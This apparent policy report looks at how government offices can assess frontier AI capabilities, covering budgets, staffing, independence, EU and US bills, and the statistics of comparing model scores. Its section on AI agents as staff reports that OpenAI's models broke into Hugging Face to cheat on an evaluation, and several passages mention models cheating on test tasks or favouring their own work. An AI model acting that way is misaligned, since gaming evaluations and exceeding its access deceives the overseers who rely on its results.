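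An office can review entries on fast-changing abilities more often than the rest. If it has 12 entries and reviews them all quarterly, it does 48 reviews a year. If only four of the abilities are changing fast, it can review those quarterly and the other eight annually, which takes 24 reviews. It can revise those eight sooner if a trigger occurs.

Developers can fairly complain if the rules change every time the evidence does. A company may spend months preparing a submission, and it needs to know which tests and safeguards the office will expect. The office can meet most of this need by keeping the assessment separate from the thresholds. It can revise assessment entries at any time but change thresholds only on set dates and after notice, except in an emergency. Lawmakers have also chosen fixed reviews. California's SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, and the FRONTIER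 Act, a bill before Congress, has its own review intervals.

If thresholds stay fixed for a year, the office has to write them clearly enough to apply to models nobody has seen yet. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about whether somebody has crossed a threshold can block action altogether. A threshold such as "a 50 percent success rate over at least ten runs on this office's private test, with safeguards off" leaves much less to argue about, though the office will have to replace the test when it stops being useful.

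An office should record every change in a public log, with the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments between versions, and that without a log outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. An office that raises a threshold just after a popular model has crossed it will also be suspected of retreating, so it should publish its reasons the same day.

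## Staff, budget and independence

An office that revises its fast-changing entries every quarter, and others whenever a trigger occurs, needs a permanent team. The main jobs require quite different skills.

| Job | Main work | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | Builds scaffolds, runs tests, reads the records of surprising results | Permanent staff, plus contractors when several models arrive together |
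| Specialist in hacking, biology or chemistry | Writes tasks and judges what a score means in practice | One permanent specialist per field, others on contract or secondment |
| Survey and forecasting staff | Words questions, recruits panelists, scores forecasts | One permanent employee, with a contractor to run the survey |
| Intelligence liaison | Brings in classified information about threats and briefs agencies on what models can do | Somebody seconded from an intelligence agency |
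| Editor | Sets each entry's level, confidence and expiry date | Permanent staff |
| Reviewer | Judges submissions | Permanent staff |

Permanent staff should control the private test tasks and make the final decision on every level. Many evaluation companies also work for developers, so a contractor could leak the tasks or might hesitate to set a level that would upset a customer. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. Contractors can safely do self-contained work, such as building a simulated network to the office's specification.

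Secondment suits the intelligence liaison role because a seconded officer already has a security clearance and knows whom to call. Britain went further in September 2025 by choosing a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as interim director of AISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Three offices compared

| Office | Staff | Money |
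|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI | Probably fewer than 85 (mid-2026) | $10 million a year, plus $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (June 2026) | €46.5 million at the start |

Only some of these figures are official. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives AISI's headcount, which AISI supplied, and both offices' starting budgets. The figure of an extra £120 million comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years. The £66 million figure comes from *AI oversight*, a column in the newspaper Mint. CAISI's headcount is inferred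 from Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while AP puts it at about eight times. The figures differ mostly because Transformer counts the loan and AP does not. By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older name.

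The EU numbers come from a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gave 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people.

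The AI Office has hired more slowly than it planned. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year, but in June 2026 Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140". AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported in July 2026 that another 38 people were joining. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while top AI companies can pay technical staff seven figures. It can hire only EU citizens, and some applicants take other jobs during the months it takes to decide. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

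AISI pays more than the civil service usually does and considers nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Hiring foreigners can make security clearance harder, but an office can divide the work so that only some staff need clearance, since engineers who maintain the scaffold, for example, don't need to read intelligence reports.

For testing closed models, computing access matters less than staff salaries, because these models normally run on the developer's machines. Computing access matters more for testing open-weight models, which the office has to run on its own, and for research that involves training. When Britain founded its institute, the government promised it priority access to new public supercomputers. In the United States, the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which is one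 reason some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to that department.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include alerting it to systemic risks. The Commission announced their appointment in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June, eight and a half months after applications closed.

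The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members and sets renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission tries to include at least one from each, and prefers the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified. Its list of members includes 11 people from other countries, one below the maximum. The nationality rule therefore leaves almost no room for more American or British experts, although most frontier developers are American.

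The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include capability testing, hacking and the measurement of training compute.

During their term, members may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A strict reading would exclude a hospital researcher who advises a small medical AI firm. Candidates only have to declare past ties, so someone could leave a developer one month and apply the next. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, is a member. The declaration covers jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding over the previous five years, including money that went to the candidate's institution. It also covers current shareholdings above a set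 size, and the Commission publishes the answers.

The panel is less independent of the Commission, which selects the members and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. Two Commission bodies, including the AI Office, run the secretariat that manages conflicts of interest. Members receive pay only for tasks the AI Office requested, so an expert who prepares a warning unprompted works unpaid.

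### Proposals to fund and codify CAISI

No statute establishes CAISI, so the executive can rename, move or close it. Three proposals in 2026 would have given it a legal basis, with very different levels of funding.

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the bill would widen the government's power to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further.

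The most generous proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Transformer reports that this provision left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, though its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

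The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would put CAISI's current work into law and require a study of moving it out of NIST. Supporters wanted to add something close to the $100 million, but House rules limited them to $20 million. In November, AP still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

Even $100 million would only be an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend the money but doesn't provide it. CAISI would still depend on yearly appropriations, and a developer unhappy with its findings could lobby Congress over them.

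### A small office's yearly workload

Suppose a small office tests 12 models a year in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and autonomy. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years, so 12 a year is slightly below its pace. The other assumptions are rough guesses.

| Work | Assumption | Staff-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 12 models × 4 areas × 3 weeks | 144 |
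| Replacing worn-out tests | 4 areas × 20 weeks | 80 |
| Scanning public sources | One person full time | 44 |
| Judging submissions | 12 models × 3 weeks | 36 |
| Revising entries | 24 scheduled and 6 early revisions × 1 week | 30 |
| Expert surveys | 4 rounds × 6 weeks | 24 |
| **Total** | | **358** |

If each person works 44 weeks a year, this takes just over eight people. Adding a quarter for management, security and legal advice brings the total to about ten. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $2 million a year.

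The next table changes one assumption at a time, first by doubling it and then across a plausible range.

| Assumption | Extra staff-weeks if it doubles | Plausible range | Total over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-weeks per test | 144 | 1 to 8 | 262 to 598 |
| Models per year | 180 | 6 to 24 | 268 to 538 |
| Weeks to replace each area's tests | 80 | 10 to 60 | 318 to 518 |
| Test areas | 224 | 3 to 6 | 302 to 470 |
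| Survey rounds | 24 | 2 to 12 | 346 to 406 |
| Revisions | 30 | 12 to 60 | 340 to 388 |

Doubling the number of test areas adds the most work, because staff must create and run separate tests for each area. But the office can choose how many areas to cover. It knows much less about how long each test will take, so the estimate of staff-weeks per test matters most to the budget. One staff-week might be enough to rerun an automated test with a frozen scaffold. Eight would let engineers improve the scaffold, repeat the test and check the records for cheating. Surveys and revisions barely change the total, so cutting them would save little.

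Yearly totals also don't show how many people the office needs in its busiest weeks. If four models arrive in the same month, testing them within four weeks takes 12 people, although the average need over the year is between three and four. The office can borrow engineers from other agencies, keep contractors on call or test some models late. If it tests late, it should choose in advance which areas can wait.

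A team of ten could maintain an assessment but would depend on research done elsewhere. AISI's technical staff of about 90 also study safeguards, publish testing software and run experiments, including one on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. A small country would probably do better to reuse AISI's tools and spend its staff time on the models and threats that matter most locally.

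### Independence from developers and from ministers

In April 2026, CAISI hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as its director. Burns started on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post, as cited in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk, also citing the Post, says the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

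His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). NIST's director became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent one in November.

A director's recent employer is a legitimate concern at an office that compares developers. American ethics rules generally bar officials from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency gives permission. If two of 12 engineers came from Anthropic, the other ten can still test its models. But the rule works badly for a director from Anthropic, because almost any comparison of frontier models includes the company's. That was a reason to choose someone else, but the time to raise it was before the appointment. Removing a director over a quarrel with one company also gives the remaining staff reason to think that their own past employers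 may count against them.

Political pressure continued after Burns left. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. AP later wrote that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that CAISI will alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

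Jade Leung served as chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. This gave the institute a direct route to the prime minister, but it also meant that the same person was helping to produce the evidence and advising on what to do about it. Leung left both full-time roles in September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, alongside a part-time Stanford fellowship, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

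A law that only confirms CAISI's existence wouldn't stop a president from replacing its director. Fixed publication dates might help more, because people would notice a missing report. The office could also let its chief editor publish a dissent if a minister changes an entry's level.

Rules on shareholdings are easier to write. US criminal law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, with exceptions for small holdings. An oversight office could go further and ban staff from owning shares in any frontier developer. But engineers who leave a private company may own shares they can't easily sell. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list on the stock market, which should make a ban less of an obstacle. Until then, the office could let new staff keep such shares for a year and exclude them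 from work on that developer.

Moves from a regulator to a developer are probably more dangerous than moves the other way, since an engineer hoping for a job at a developer has a reason to assess its models leniently. The EU's staff regulations require officials to report any new job for two years after they leave. The institution can forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests.

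Strict versions of these rules can exclude the people who know most. Few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model, and somebody on a two-year contract won't accept a two-year ban on returning to the industry. AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its results suggest that it was right to. An office could instead require departing staff to wait six months before joining a developer, and pay them during that time. If four people earning $120,000 left each year, this would cost $240,000, or less than 2 percent of CAISI's 2026 funding. Leavers would still know the private test tasks, so the office would have to replace some of those tasks.

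Gifts from developers are a separate risk. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may do little harm there because the lab's job is to detect biological threats, but an oversight office that relied on them would have a reason to avoid offending the donors. Such an office can often afford to pay for its own testing. At the median cost of $168 for a successful run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy range would cost about $2,000, roughly the cost of an engineer for two days.

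### AI agents as staff

AI agents could do some of this work, but they are probably better suited to the routine parts than to the judgements that editors and reviewers make. Agents can be given clear instructions for rerunning an automated test or turning building permits into dated records, and somebody can check the results. Deciding which of many results should change an entry lacks both clear instructions and a checkable result, and METR has warned that models do worse on messier work.

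An agent acting as editor might miss the key finding or choose its own draft over a colleague's better one, and a benchmark score wouldn't show this. The office should therefore test agents on its own past work. It could give an agent the evidence behind a recent edition, but not the edition itself, which the agent must not have seen before. Staff who didn't work on that edition could then grade the agent's entries and the published ones without knowing which are which.

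If agents halved the human time needed for scanning, testing and replacing tests, that would save 134 of the 358 staff-weeks and reduce the team from about ten people to between six and seven. This estimate is optimistic, because somebody has to check the agents' work, and a mostly correct draft can take a long time to fix if nobody knows which parts are wrong.

Agents also create conflicts of interest. A Claude agent that grades Claude's test results might favour Claude, and an office that sends OpenAI's confidential submission to Anthropic's servers gives it to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on the office's own machines avoids the second problem but lowers the quality of the work somewhat. Staff also have to keep the agents away from scoring code and answer keys, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

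Developers use agents too, so the number of models may rise as testing takes less staff time. If the office had to test 24 models a year instead of 12, the extra 12 would take 108 staff-weeks even with the agents' help, which would use up most of the time the agents save.

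## Using the assessment to judge a submitted model

Suppose a developer asks an office to review a model that solved 62 of the 100 tasks in the office's private hacking test. The comparator in the current assessment, the strongest model already on sale, solved 55 of 100 similar tasks when the office tested it in the summer. The developer trained the new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and hopes to release it in January.

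The reviewer has to decide whether the rules cover this model, how much scrutiny it deserves, which tests to require, what to compare the results with, and what conditions or expiry date to attach. She can use the assessment for all five decisions, but how she can act on them depends on where she works. Leaving aside the American state laws, only one of the main legal texts is in force.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Would a developer need approval before release? |
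|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal (July bill, later revised) | No, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal (Senate bill) | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal (discussion draft) | It would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release |
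| Center for AI Policy's model permit law | Proposal (an advocacy group's draft from 2024) | Yes, for the systems of greatest concern |

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lori Trahan, who led the bill with Obernolte, has since revised it without him.

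Targeted News Service dates Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act to 3 December. The two Democrats and one Republican behind the SAFE AI Act described it as a floor that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and note that none now overrides stronger state laws.

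### Which models are covered

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are mainly models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training the submitted model took three times that, so the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can check that argument against the assessment.

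The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to give facts and reasons, and a good assessment entry would already contain most of them. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act doesn't oblige it to.

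The Commission can raise or lower the compute figure through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Parliament and the Council have three months to reject. The digital omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the deadlines for high-risk uses of AI and did not change the 10^25 figure. The more important change for frontier models came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules.

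The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it would not cover the submitted model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review this threshold and the Act's financial thresholds at least every two years. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware, but could only raise the thresholds.

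Allowing the compute threshold only to rise seems backwards, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The Under Secretary could find that a model just below the threshold presents a catastrophic risk and still have no power to cover it. There is also a case for raising the threshold, since cheap computing will eventually put harmless models above it, but if it can never be lowered, it will miss more and more dangerous models.

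The EU's definition has a different weakness. Because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, a developer can argue after a year or two that its model no longer belongs on the list. The developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has new reasons. But the model may still be as useful to an attacker as it was when the Commission designated it. The assessment should therefore record what the model can do, as well as how far it trails the most advanced models.

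### How much scrutiny a model gets

The AI Act imposes the same basic duties on every model with systemic risk, so the AI Office has to choose which ones to examine more closely. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for the source code as well as ordinary access to the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

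Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lets a signatory do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process. On light benchmarks for each risk, the new model should score at most negligibly higher than the old one. A seven-point rise in the hacking score would be hard to call negligible, so the submitted model would probably have to go through the full process.

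Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, scrutiny would depend mainly on the size of the company:

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

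A developer has to meet both conditions to enter a tier. A company that spent $15 billion on AI and earned $4 billion would therefore escape continuing assessment, even if it had the world's most capable model. Congress could learn of this from an assessment, but the Under Secretary couldn't move the company up a tier.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Policy's model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would sort systems into four levels of concern and offer a short exemption form for narrow tools such as fraud detection. That exemption would save reviewers a lot of time, since most AI products are unrelated to the threats in an assessment.

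An office that can set its own level of scrutiny could tie it to the capability thresholds in the assessment. Suppose extra safeguards begin at 70 percent on the private hacking test. With 100 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the submitted model's score is about 52 to 72 percent. Because that range includes 70 percent, the model may already have reached the threshold and should get a full review, whatever the comparator scored.

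### Which tests to require

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The state of the art changes, so the AI Office needs a current list of the tests that still work. If the submitted model's developer relied on a public hacking benchmark on which last year's models already scored 98 percent, the reviewer could use the assessment to explain why that result doesn't count.

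The FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of tests largely to the verification organisations. To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that lists its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. If changes in technology made an organisation's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence.

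Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model, praises the bill for not writing one testing method into law. That flexibility is valuable because a hacking test can go from unsolved to solved within months. But revoking a licence is a severe penalty for having an outdated test, which will happen to every verifier regularly. If three organisations all used a test that a new model solved completely, the Under Secretary might have to revoke three licences and leave the largest developers with nobody to assess them. An official who wanted to avoid this would be tempted to call the methods adequate for too long. A rule that withdrew the outdated test and gave the organisation 60 days to replace it would probably be easier to enforce.

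Some proposals give the government more of this work. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write risk-based standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. Government and independent experts would also test continuously.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is too strong for hacking, where offices have tests with clear results, but much closer to the truth for loss of control and for how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. If an assessment states its confidence separately for each ability, lawmakers can see which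 requirements an office could apply now.

### What a seven-point difference shows

The submitted model solved 7 more tasks than the comparator. To see whether that means anything, the reviewer calculates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −7 to +21 points. Two equally capable models would show a difference at least as large as the observed one in about three comparisons out of ten. The results are consistent with no gain and with a gain of 20 points, so they don't show whether the new model is stronger.

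The easiest next step is to run the comparator again on the same 100 tasks, with the same scaffold and token limit as the new model. The comparator's summer score may be low only because the office's tools were worse then. In two weeks of scaffold work, AISI raised one model's score by more than the difference between the two models here.

Using the same tasks also removes much of the noise. Suppose the comparator scores 55 again, and the new model solves eight tasks that the comparator fails but fails only one that the comparator solves. The standard error falls to about 3 points and the interval runs from 1 to 13, so the new model does look stronger. If those counts were 14 and seven, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the interval would still include zero.

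The reviewer should next ask for the records of the tasks that only the new model solved. If it cheated on four of them, most of the difference disappears. If it solved two that no earlier model had solved, such as getting past a working security team, those two may matter more than the average score. She should also ask for a run with a much larger token budget, because an attacker would not stop at the office's limit.

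More tasks would help, but an office would need about 770 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 7-point difference between models tested on separate sets of tasks. It would probably learn more for the same money from a few runs on a difficult simulated network.

Whether the model can go on sale in the meantime depends on who bears the burden of proof. In a FRONTIER emergency hearing, the Commerce Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for stopping the model. This result alone would not be enough, so the model could be released. Under a permit system, the developer would normally have to show that the model was safe enough. An interval that reaches 21 points would not help it do so, and the release could be delayed.

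### Added risk and slipping standards

The reviewer's conclusion also depends on which model she compares the new one with. Suppose the best model that anyone can download solved 48 of 100 tasks. The new model's score is still 62, which is 14 points higher. The interval for that difference runs from just above zero to 28, so the score now indicates a stronger model.

People who favour judging added risk, also called marginal risk, would compare a new model with whatever attackers can already use. They argue that any other baseline ignores the models that already exist, and that blocking a model no better than a downloadable one mainly deprives defenders and everyone else of a useful product.

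Critics reply that the standard weakens with every release. Suppose a model scores 55 and each of its next five successors scores 7 points more than the one before. If each model were tested on a separate set of 100 tasks, none of the five differences would be statistically significant, so a reviewer who compared each model only with its predecessor could approve all five. The last would score 90, although nobody would have decided that a model with that score was acceptable.

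One developer's weak safeguards can also lead others to relax theirs. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce any change, confirm that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect its model better than the competitor. Those conditions help, but if several companies had similar policies, one poorly safeguarded release could lead all of them to relax their requirements.

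The FRONTIER Act's July text addresses part of this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model, the bill's term for general-purpose AI. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information was already available. This keeps the comparison tied to what people could learn without AI, even after other developers have released models that provide the same information.

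The exclusion has gaps. Once somebody posts a model's answer on a website, a developer might argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model. The same definition covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it matters little for a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself.

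Fixed limits avoid the problem more directly. An office could require strong safeguards for any model that scores above 70 percent, regardless of what other companies have released. Amodei's outline for legislation includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a much stricter limit, a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI.

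A fixed limit can also become outdated. If companies patch the flaws that models exploit, a score of 70 percent may be less dangerous in 2028 than it is now. If a downloadable model reaches 80 percent, a limit of 70 percent will restrict legitimate customers while attackers use the downloadable model. The limit also depends on a test that may work for only a few months. OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would face the same difficulty.

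Under the FRONTIER Act's overall standard, a developer's safeguards would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard doesn't set a fixed limit or compare the model with others. It can also loosen, because it permits more risk as models become more useful.

The critics seem to be right about the danger, but added risk is still useful for choosing between safeguards. An office could combine the two approaches. It would set a fixed limit and require strong safeguards for any model above it, regardless of which other models are available. It would compare each model below the limit with both the best downloadable model and a model from a fixed date, such as January 2026, so that everyone can see how much small increases have added up. It should usually leave closed models out of the baseline, because their developers can monitor users, add safeguards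 or withdraw the model.

If the office later raised the limit because defences had improved, it would have to publish the evidence, which would make the decision much easier to criticise than a series of approvals that each looked reasonable.

### Conditions and expiry dates

Because the evidence on the submitted model is unclear, a reviewer with licensing powers might approve it until 1 March 2027, when the example hacking entry expires. Until then, the developer would have to keep its safeguards against hacking on, withhold the weights, and tell the office about any new tool that at least doubled the length of task the model could handle. A reviewer with advisory powers could recommend the same conditions, but the developer would be free to ignore them.

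An expiry date works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, people will keep their copies. When a developer asks to release weights, the reviewer should therefore ask what people will be able to do with the model in two years, with better tools and further training. She will have to rely more on forecasts than on today's score.

The AI Act doesn't set an expiry date for approvals because it doesn't grant them. The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An uncertain seven-point difference would hardly justify any of these measures. The code of practice comes closer to setting an expiry date, since signatories generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

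The FRONTIER Act's July text would also rely on repeated assessment. A verification organisation would report on each very large developer at least every six months. If new information or unexpected abilities showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the organisation would have seven days to say so. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident or a significant change to a model. These provisions would work much like the revision triggers in an office's own assessment, but they would cover only the few largest companies.

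The bill sets expiry dates for prohibitions. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal", so a six-month-old assessment would not be enough.

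Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal with a much longer interval, under which AI companies would need a public charter and have to renew it every 10 years. Ten years may be reasonable for checking who owns a company and how it governs itself, but a decision about what its models can do would be out of date within months. The framework would also require separate federal approval for high-risk systems.

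The SAFE AI Act could limit the pace of progress as well as the use of a particular model. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require companies to state and observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. That growth would be hard to measure. METR's interval for the doubling time is 104 to 158 days, so CAISI couldn't tell whether the industry was breaking a limit of one doubling every 120 days. The draft would also allow limits on development inputs, which companies could measure more precisely.

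Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's central rate, time horizons would grow about twentyfold in that period. Congress would therefore do better to specify how the government sets a threshold than to write today's number into the law.

### The developer's right to contest the baseline

A developer should be able to see any comparison that led the office to decide against it, because the office may have tested the older model with a weaker scaffold, chosen the wrong version, or made an arithmetic mistake. METR's correction to its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that careful evaluators make such mistakes too.

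The FRONTIER Act's July text would give developers strong rights after a provisional order. A developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The developer would get all the information the Secretary had relied on. It could also apply to have the order lifted, with an answer due in 14 days, and challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

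These deadlines leave the government little time. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decided on day 40, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. After missing that deadline, the Secretary could issue another provisional order only on materially different facts. An office that began measuring its comparator only after the first order would risk missing the deadline.

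The AI Act gives companies at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts against a model, unless the matter is too urgent. A company can also respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

Giving the developer all the information used in the assessment can damage it. If the office hands over its private hacking tasks, the developer could use them in training and the office would have to replace them. If the comparator is a rival's unreleased model, the record may contain that rival's secrets. The July text would require the Secretary to share "all information" behind an order and states no exception for either case.

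An office can avoid most of this by preparing its baselines for a possible dispute. It could base any adverse decision on a released model that the developer can test itself. It could also disclose the scaffold, token limit, dates, scores and a sample of retired tasks, and let an independent expert inspect the current tasks. In the invented case, the developer would probably argue, correctly, that the office should have run the comparator again.

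Procedural rights can also be too strong. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### The case against licensing

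Opponents of licensing doubt that reviewers can judge a model well enough to control its release. A reviewer couldn't tell from scores of 62 and 55 which of two models was stronger. A licensing office would have to make many such decisions under pressure from developers and politicians, and its mistakes would delay useful products. Licensing might also protect large companies from competition, since they can afford to prepare long submissions and wait for an answer. Foreign developers could still publish their weights, so domestic businesses might have to wait for permission to sell capabilities that anyone could get from a downloaded model.

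One reply is that offices can't improve their judgement without access to models and test data. Congress could establish a testing programme before it decides on licences. Another proposal, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create one to provide Congress with evidence for later federal oversight. This is sensible if the programme produces results quickly, but companies would be releasing models in the meantime.

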